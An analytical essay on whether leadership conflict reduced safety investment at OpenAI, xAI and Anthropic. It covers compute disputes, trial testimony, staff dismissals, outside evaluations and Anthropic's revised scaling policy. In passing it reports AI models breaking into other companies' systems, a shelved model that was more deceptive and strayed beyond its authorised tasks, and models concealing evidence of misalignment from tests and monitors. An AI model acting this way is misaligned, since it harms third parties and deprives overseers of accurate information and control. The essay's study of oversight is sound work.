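Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power worsened after the dispute. Another disagreed, saying the problem had existed from the start.

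Both could be right, since the chip shortage could have begun before the board dispute and worsened afterward. All the sources agreed that the team never had close to 20%, which suggests that the shortage began early. Leike's complaint that it was "getting harder and harder" to do the research suggests that it then got worse.

The five-to-one majority among the sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who work on or around the same team talk to each other and may arrive at a shared explanation for its failure. They also had little to compare with, since the team had existed for only about four months before the dispute, long enough for one or two quarterly budgets. The team was recruiting during that time and its experiments were probably getting larger, so the number of refusals could have risen because it was asking for more.

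The evidence that the team lost its sponsor is stronger. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to get it computing power. Some press reports said he still led the team remotely after the dispute, but people familiar with the team's work denied this and said he had no access to that work. People close to the team named the sponsor, the resource he had fought for and roughly when he stopped, whereas investigators in the Texas City and Ministry of Defence cases mostly had to infer how a change of leaders affected particular decisions.

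Yet Sutskever did not get the team its 20% while he was there, although he was both chief scientist and a director. His absence can explain why access got worse, but not why it was already poor. His influence may also have been weakening before November. He testified in 2026 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Because the hostility was older than the Superalignment team itself, the months from July to November 2023 are a poor baseline for measuring the effects of that hostility.

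Murati's involvement makes it less likely that the refusals were punishment for Sutskever's part in the dismissal. She wanted Altman to remain chief executive, but she testified that he had undermined her and turned executives against one another, so she seems unlikely to have helped him take revenge. She and McGrew may simply have had more requests than chips, with nobody of Sutskever's rank left to argue for this team.

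Competition and OpenAI's growing focus on products would have made it hard for the team to get chips under almost any chief executive, because its work might not produce useful results for years. Platformer, citing The Atlantic, reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 partly because it feared Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Campbell testified that the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products during her years there.

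After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe. If OpenAI moved chips from the Superalignment team to safety testing, its total safety investment may not have fallen, though it would have been devoting fewer resources to the problem it had called unsolved in July 2023.

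Most plausibly, the team was short of computing power from the start because the rest of a growing company wanted the same chips, and the dispute removed the person most likely to change that. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing its quarterly computing allocations for July 2023 to May 2024 and the outcome of each team's flex requests. If its leaders refused other research teams' requests just as often, the dispute would look much less important.

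### Whether concerns about safety led to the dispute

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and several people involved in the 2023 dispute testified.

Murati's most specific allegation concerned the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews new models before release. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* adds that she checked with another executive, Jason Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's, and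 had the safety board review the model anyway.

If Murati's account is accurate, the review went ahead because she, a senior manager who has since left OpenAI, chose to check. A safety board that depends on managers doing this has less authority than its formal role implies.

Musk's lawyer made the more serious allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer was probably referring to the same model as Murati, in which case her account contradicts the claim that it was released without a review. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board should not tolerate such conduct, but he was assuming that the allegation was true.

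OpenAI's safety board had trouble asserting its authority well before the dispute. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, wrote to Altman that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 before the safety board approved it. They added that Microsoft first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee reported the test.

The directors' complaints about Altman mostly concerned honesty and oversight. McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for the board. Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without properly informing it.

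OpenAI's managers denied in 2023 that safety was the reason for Altman's dismissal. The day after it, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal was not a response to the company's safety practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communication". Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion in its later review. Murati described her own concern as "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another".

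The two sets of statements don't necessarily conflict. Shear ruled out a specific disagreement, but the directors could still have worried about overseeing safety under a chief executive they did not trust. If Altman misled Murati about the review, for example, directors who relied on him might have believed lawyers had approved an exemption. Concern about safety was therefore probably one reason the directors cared so much about honesty. There is much less evidence that the dispute began as a fight over safety staff or computing power.

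### OpenAI's defence and the verdict

OpenAI's witnesses disputed Musk's claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. Its "chief futurist" testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting when he questioned Musk's own commitment to AI safety (Miller, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, 2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The company also argued that it needed far more capital than a traditional nonprofit could raise (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

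The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to PBS's *Jury sides with OpenAI*. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

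The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati or whether OpenAI had neglected safety. The testimony is still more useful than most anonymous accounts, since the witnesses were named and could be prosecuted for perjury. Some had an interest in the outcome. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Murati's evidence is more credible because parts of it did not help Musk, particularly her statement that she had wanted Altman to stay.

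### Exit agreements that discouraged criticism

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to discuss any of this. Kahn reported that the company made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI could take back their vested equity, the stake they had already earned, if they broke the agreement or acknowledged that the clause existed. Employees heard that they would also lose it if they refused to sign.

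After the news site Vox revealed these terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was correcting its paperwork, and he invited former employees worried about what they had signed to contact him.

A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out. Former employees can't easily tell whether the company is bluffing, and their equity may be worth more than years of salary. OpenAI's agreements could have silenced people who had already left and would otherwise have been freer to speak than current staff, much as job insecurity seems to suppress accident reports.

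The senators who wrote to Altman in July 2024 were also concerned that OpenAI might punish critics by excluding them from tender offers, which are organised sales that let employees of a private company sell their shares for cash. They asked the company to remove any provisions allowing this. OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. The following day, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman about the agreements and a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

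The agreements make it harder to judge what happened to safety work after the dispute. Former employees with mild criticisms had good reason to stay silent, so a lack of public complaints in early 2024 would not have meant that safety staff were satisfied. Those who spoke despite the risk may have been unusually unhappy. Kahn's sources remained anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both, so readers cannot tell who saw the decisions about computing power being made and who heard about them from colleagues.

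## OpenAI in 2026: safety merged into research, resignations and dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who also manages research, and around the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers. Between these events it shelved a model that had failed alignment tests. Critics saw the merger and the dismissals as signs that safety staff were losing influence, but the shelved model is evidence that safety staff could still stop a release.

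The merger came after two years in which OpenAI had repeatedly closed or moved safety teams:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes the Superalignment team |
| Summer 2024 | Aleksander Mądry stops leading the Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, and the team joins the Safety Systems group |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI dissolves its AGI Readiness team after Miles Brundage, who led it, leaves |
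| 2025 | The official in charge of catastrophic risks steps down |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team and makes the leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. By that August, he said, only about 16 remained. These figures are one former employee's estimate and don't include people working on the safety of current products. He said nobody had coordinated the departures and people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

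A former senior employee quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* was more worried about Mądry's reassignment, calling him at one point the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". If so, OpenAI's safety staff lost a second sponsor within months of Sutskever's departure. The source was anonymous, though, and may have underrated people with less visible influence.

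### The July 2026 reorganisation

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. His work included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). On 10 July 2026 WIRED reported that he was leaving after a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

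Stan notes that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years. It is therefore unclear how independent the safety teams were just before the July change, which may have been smaller than it appeared.

Chen gave a practical reason for the change, writing that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". Shorter cycles can reduce safety investment per model even if the safety team stays the same size. For example, if 40 people each spend 48 weeks a year testing models, they can spend 480 person-weeks on each of four releases, but only 240 on each of eight. To test each model as thoroughly as before, OpenAI would have to double the staff or make each tester twice as productive.

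AI agents could supply some of that extra productivity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's researchers gave agents longer and more complex work during 2026. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Should safety report to research?

The main argument for merging safety into research is that a model can do damage long before its release. An agent may misbehave during training or internal use, so a review just before launch comes too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, therefore describes safeguards at three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Safety staff in the research organisation can more easily change how a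 model is trained and are less likely to test an outdated version.

Glaese could also be a stronger sponsor than Heidecke was. The Superalignment team ran short of chips partly because nobody senior enough argued for it. An executive who manages both research and safety might be able to move computing power between them without anyone's permission.

The main objection concerns this same power. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, points out that Glaese reports to Chen, so the safety teams answer to the executive responsible for building new models. When a test result justifies a delay, Glaese has to weigh it against research goals she is also responsible for. Two separate department heads might take the disagreement to a more senior manager, but a single head can settle it without anyone else knowing.

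The RAF Nimrod is a warning here because Group Captain Baber was both the leader of its project team and the team's project engineer. The analogy is limited because an inspector outside the maintenance team can examine a forty-year-old aircraft design, while much AI safety work consists of experiments on models that are still changing.

The two arguments are about different tasks. Research into making models behave well benefits from being close to training, but a decision on whether a model is safe enough to release benefits from independence. OpenAI could combine the research and leave the decision to someone outside Chen's organisation. It has an internal deployment safety board, and in 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its directors. Murati's testimony suggests that the internal board could be bypassed unless a senior manager insisted on a review. Whether the merger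 weakened safety therefore depends largely on who can refuse a release that Glaese and Chen want. A review of the merger, done in advance and published, could have settled this.

### The October dismissals

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, most seriously those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the incident. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. The two published a report in late August and called their investigation "brief". In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting that the company may have limited the audit.

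About a month after the report, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, relay their accounts:

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation | The way he communicated with METR |
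| Mikita Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and work on keeping AI models easy to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Accessing an executive's email |

Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed that access when she asked.

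On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors could see. They also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information.

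OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI also said each of the three had broken the rules more than once, but did not publish details. METR declined to comment.

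OpenAI's statements about METR are hard to reconcile with Korbak's. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it involved such work. Korbak could be right about what a manager told him even if OpenAI had other reasons that it did not explain to him.

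Even a real breach of the rules would not settle the matter, because companies often punish some employees for small breaches that they tolerate in others. Better evidence would be how OpenAI treated people outside the safety teams who shared similar information or kept access to an inbox they no longer needed. OpenAI's silence on the details is weak evidence of guilt, because employers have legal reasons not to discuss individual dismissals.

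Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage people from raising concerns. Remaining staff don't know exactly what the three did, so they can't be sure what is safe to do. Wang wrote that the message to colleagues was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Probst and colleagues found that workers with insecure jobs report fewer accidents, which makes such an effect plausible. But the evidence that it happened at OpenAI comes mainly from the dismissed employees. A survey of the safety teams before and after October would be more convincing.

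### METR's access after the dismissals

OpenAI had given METR considerable access before October, and it has since agreed to give more:

| Date | What OpenAI provided or agreed to provide |
|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | Its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and non-public information about monitoring |
| June 2026 | Information about incidents inside the company |
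| Summer 2026 | Internal records about the Hugging Face incident |
| November 2026 (agreed) | Versions of a model saved during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with records of its behaviour and of what the monitors caught |

The early entries come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and its June assessment of the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November terms, under which METR would set its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and look for failures OpenAI had missed. OpenAI and METR had also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

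OpenAI did not end its work with METR, although the three researchers had feared it would. Their fear may still have been reasonable, because their letter drew so much attention to METR that dropping it would have embarrassed OpenAI. The agreement is only a plan, and its first phase covers a single training run.

The new access fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators on 12 September. The programme described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, admitted staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

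Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's two reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

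If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule may protect trade secrets, but it prevents worried employees from using the programme to raise concerns privately. After three dismissals in which contact with outsiders was at issue, few employees are likely to volunteer. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

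Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which OpenAI created voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem right, because METR will see more of OpenAI's training than it did in the spring but much less of the company than an employee does.

### Robinson's resignation and the shelved model

David Robinson quit OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led transparency work on the safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that trial and error had served OpenAI well but was no longer safe as its models became more capable. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear plants, with slow planning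 and layers of backup, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster.

Robinson praised his former colleagues and blamed the company's pace and culture rather than a contest between executives. He wrote the reports for 12 launches, so he was well placed to notice whether testers were rushed. But he saw the problem from one position, and his essay argues for change without measuring how testing time fell. Changing the culture might not be enough either, since Hausman thought the safety gains at reactors depended on a regulator that could shut the reactors down.

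OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Shortly before, in late September, it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not pass its safety tests. Robinson's account would not lead one to expect this decision. Reuters reported at the time that, according to Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

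OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is the best evidence that its safeguards still worked after the merger. Shelving a finished model is expensive, and competitors can use the delay to win customers. If the merger had left safety staff unable to hold up a launch, OpenAI would probably have released the model or quietly reinterpreted the results. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning over the summer and restricted its use of advanced models because of safety and security concerns. In November, OpenAI said that stricter release requirements were slowing it down.

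But OpenAI was under exceptional scrutiny at the time. The Hugging Face incident was recent, senators were asking questions, and releasing a model known to be deceptive could have been bad for business as well as dangerous. A similar decision made under less scrutiny, with a competitor about to launch, would reveal more about the safety teams' authority. Outsiders also don't know whether Jain made the decision, recommended it or only announced it.

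OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Passing tests that an earlier model failed could mean that researchers fixed the problem or that the new model became better at hiding it. METR had warned in June that far fewer signs of misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried. It said that a traditional evaluation before release could not rule out concealment, and that doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. METR's planned study of OpenAI's training is therefore directly relevant to how much reassurance the company's own tests can give.

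OpenAI has also continued to publish safety work. *How we measure alignment* (2026), dated 3 December, explains the company's fixed tests, its monitoring during training and use, and its attempts to provoke bad behaviour, along with the weaknesses of each. The paper is better evidence about the quality of the work than about the resources behind it, because a company can publish good research while cutting the number of people who do it.

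### Leadership conflict, or reorganisation under pressure?

The July changes look like executive turnover and reorganisation. There is no public sign that Heidecke and Chen were fighting over control. Chen attributed the changes to OpenAI releasing models faster, which fits competition between developers at least as well as it fits leadership conflict. A private disagreement over priorities could still have contributed to Heidecke's departure.

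Several other people responsible for safety or ethics left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. With Heidecke, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers, that makes eight named departures between July and early October.

Eight departures mean little without a comparison. Axios was reporting on wider turnover before OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public, and the head of its revenue organisation also left. Earlier in the year, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) described another change of duties among executives, prompted by Fidji Simo's medical leave. OpenAI has the figures needed to check whether safety managers left more often than sales or product managers of the same rank. If they did not,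 their departures would be poor evidence that OpenAI was pushing safety aside.

The October dispute was closer to leadership conflict because it concerned priorities. Balesni said OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. But none of them was trying to take control of OpenAI, and its leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations. Altman had backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive for the industry to slow down. The episode is probably best described as an employment dispute over whether OpenAI was living up to principles that both sides professed.

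Safety failures may also have led to conflict. The Hugging Face incident led to an outside investigation, which put Korbak in regular contact with METR, and that contact became part of the dispute over why he lost his job. The safety failures came before the dismissals, so the dismissals cannot have caused them. The July merger also cannot explain the misbehaviour that METR described in June. By then, OpenAI had already reported that models had attempted to conceal evidence of misalignment.

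Whether 2026 was a year of erosion or reform at OpenAI depends on facts that are mostly not public:

| Question | Answer that would suggest erosion | Answer that would suggest reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a release? | Only managers who also run research | Someone outside research as well |
| How much testing does each model get? | Less, as releases speed up | As much as before, or more |
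| How did GPT-6.2 Astra pass? | OpenAI relaxed the tests or the standard | It met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed |
| What happens to critical findings by METR and Apollo? | OpenAI removes the evidence or narrows the next study | They appear in public and OpenAI acts on them |
| Who replaces Heidecke? | Someone with less authority, or nobody | A permanent head who can delay a launch |

By early December, about five months after WIRED reported Heidecke's departure, OpenAI had apparently not named a permanent head of safety systems. An interim head may hesitate to oppose the executives who will choose the permanent one, although Jain's part in the Astra decision suggests that she had some power.

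The outside assessments should produce some of the missing evidence first. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to judge how well the company's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. If both pilots started when the organisations announced them, Transluce would finish around the end of 2026 and Apollo in March 2027.

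## xAI and Anthropic: two comparison cases

OpenAI's competitors face a similar race for customers and chips, so they can help show whether leadership conflict reduces safety investment beyond the effect of competition. xAI had lost every co-founder except Elon Musk by the end of March 2026. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026 and did not cite a dispute among its leaders as a reason. Neither company is a clean comparison, because xAI seems to have had weak safety work before most of its founders left, and Anthropic later delayed a model to improve safety while competition was just as intense.

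### xAI's departures

Musk and 11 others founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Co-founders began leaving in 2024, and the pace increased sharply in 2026. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in a share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures about a week later, within a day of each other. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that half of the 12 founders had gone by then. The last two apart from Musk left in late March, according to The Next Web (2026). About a dozen senior engineers had also left, according to Fortune (2026). By May a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, was in charge of xAI (Wayt, 2026, *SpaceX and xAI*).

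Much of this looks like executive turnover and reorganisation. Musk kept control throughout, and told staff that he was restructuring xAI "to improve speed of execution", according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. He also wrote on X that the company had had to "part with some people", so at least some of the departures were forced. The clearest hint of conflict is that Ba reportedly resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models. That would be a dispute about priorities, though apparently not about safety. Ba thanked Musk warmly in public, but this is weak evidence that they were on good terms, because a departing founder has little to gain from a quarrel.

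The upheaval also hurt xAI's commercial work. Fortune reported that the company had paused Macrohard, its project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, after the project's leader left within weeks of his appointment. Any decline in xAI's safety testing during the same months would therefore not show that anyone had singled out safety for cuts.

### Low from the start?

The harshest descriptions of safety at xAI come from two former employees who spoke to The Verge. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, and that Musk had pushed to make Grok less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* also quotes a description of safety as "a dead org" and notes that at least one of the two had left before the February departures, so that person's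 account largely describes conditions that already existed when Wu and Ba resigned.

Grok's record supports the same conclusion. By mid-February, users had made more than a million sexualised images with it, including fake images of real women and of children. Working safeguards would have blocked most of these requests. The scandal was well under way before the last five co-founders left.

"Zero" is probably an exaggeration, at least for xAI's whole history. Norman Mu, who led a safety team there, wrote in a farewell post that the team had produced xAI's first risk management framework, its first model cards (documents that describe a model's tests and limits) and several rounds of safety training. These show that xAI once paid people to do safety work, but not how thoroughly it tested Grok or whether a bad result could delay a release.

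Ba's departure could still have made things worse. He led both safety and research, according to Nolan, so xAI may have lost the most senior person responsible for both. But a senior advocate for safety can only help if the person in charge can be persuaded, and the former employees described Musk as the obstacle. When one person controls a company, their opinion of safety work can explain a small safety team, even without any conflict or competition.

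Competition probably mattered too. The Decoder reports frustration inside xAI over Grok's failure to catch up with its rivals, and Musk said the restructuring was meant to improve speed. Safety concerns may also have caused some of the turnover, since one of the former employees said many colleagues had become disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Some of the engineers who left gave other reasons, such as starting their own companies.

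Musk's reply to the reports became the headline of MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). The idea has some merit, because people close to development can fix problems early, as with OpenAI's merger of safety and research. But some tests, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, need specialists with dedicated time. Shared responsibility can also mean that no particular person has to act, as at Macondo. xAI could support Musk's claim by naming the people who can stop a Grok release and publishing the tests they require.

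A decline in safety work is also hard to detect at an organisation that does little of it. If a leadership dispute always drove away half of a company's safety staff, a developer with 60 would lose 30, which outsiders would notice, but a developer with four would lose two, which could easily be ordinary turnover. Measuring the effect at xAI would require dated staff numbers and test records from before 2024, January 2026 and after the merger. Quotations from former employees can't replace those records, so xAI is better evidence that safety investment can be low under a stable owner than that losing the co-founders reduced it.

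### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The promise was unilateral, meaning it applied whatever other developers did.

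Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general promise. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) replaced it with two lists, one of safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of its competitors and a more ambitious one that it recommends for the whole industry. The company also promised to publish:

- a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for security, alignment and other work, which are not binding but which Anthropic will grade itself on in public
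- a risk report every three to six months, with outside experts reviewing it in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had found it unexpectedly hard to tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped in 2023. Third, some of the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the strongest standard for protecting a model from theft by leading state hackers is "currently not possible".

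The announcement does not list competition as a separate reason, but Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given what competitors were doing, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

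Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz thought blaming competitive pressure alone was too simple but not wrong.

Competition alone does not explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in 2026, because it already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The likely burden of keeping the promise had grown. In 2023 its models were far from the levels that would have required a pause. It met the next set of safeguards in May 2025 at what it called a reasonable cost. By 2026 its models were approaching levels whose requirements it might not be able to meet, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching them. A promise to pause is easy to keep until the pause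 is due, but competition then makes it very hard to keep, and a company may back out even without a leadership conflict.

The change reduced safety teams' authority, which is one part of safety investment. Anthropic had described the old policy as an "internal forcing function" because it made safeguards a requirement for launching or training a model. A safety team that wanted a delay could point to that rule. The announcement did not cut staff or computing power. Regular risk reports give outsiders more to check than before, but reporting a weak safeguard doesn't stop a launch.

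### Anthropic's other decisions

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a longer list of complaints that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published in October 2026. Besides the abandoned promise, Calvin cited deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. He also objected to a separate compliance framework that, he said, had no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

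Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the computing deals were ordinary business and that the policy changes were needed for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which its model Claude had hacked people. He also listed choices that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological misuse, support for California's AI safety law and a delay to its Mythos model.

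The items on the two lists are hard to add up. Strict filters are a direct investment in safety, while support for a law is political work that may or may not improve the company's own testing. Large computing deals help the company build more capable models, so risk could grow faster than spending on safety, even if that spending rises. As at OpenAI, quarterly figures for the computing power given to safety research would be more informative than either list.

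### The training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

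Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post understood Amodei's essay to mean that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, the company was giving safety more time and more staff nine months after weakening its policy.

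Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would give up about half its lead. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considered the plans a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. In the group's model, the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both assessments could be right, since a pause can take away much of one company's lead and still make little difference to an industry in which everyone else keeps going.

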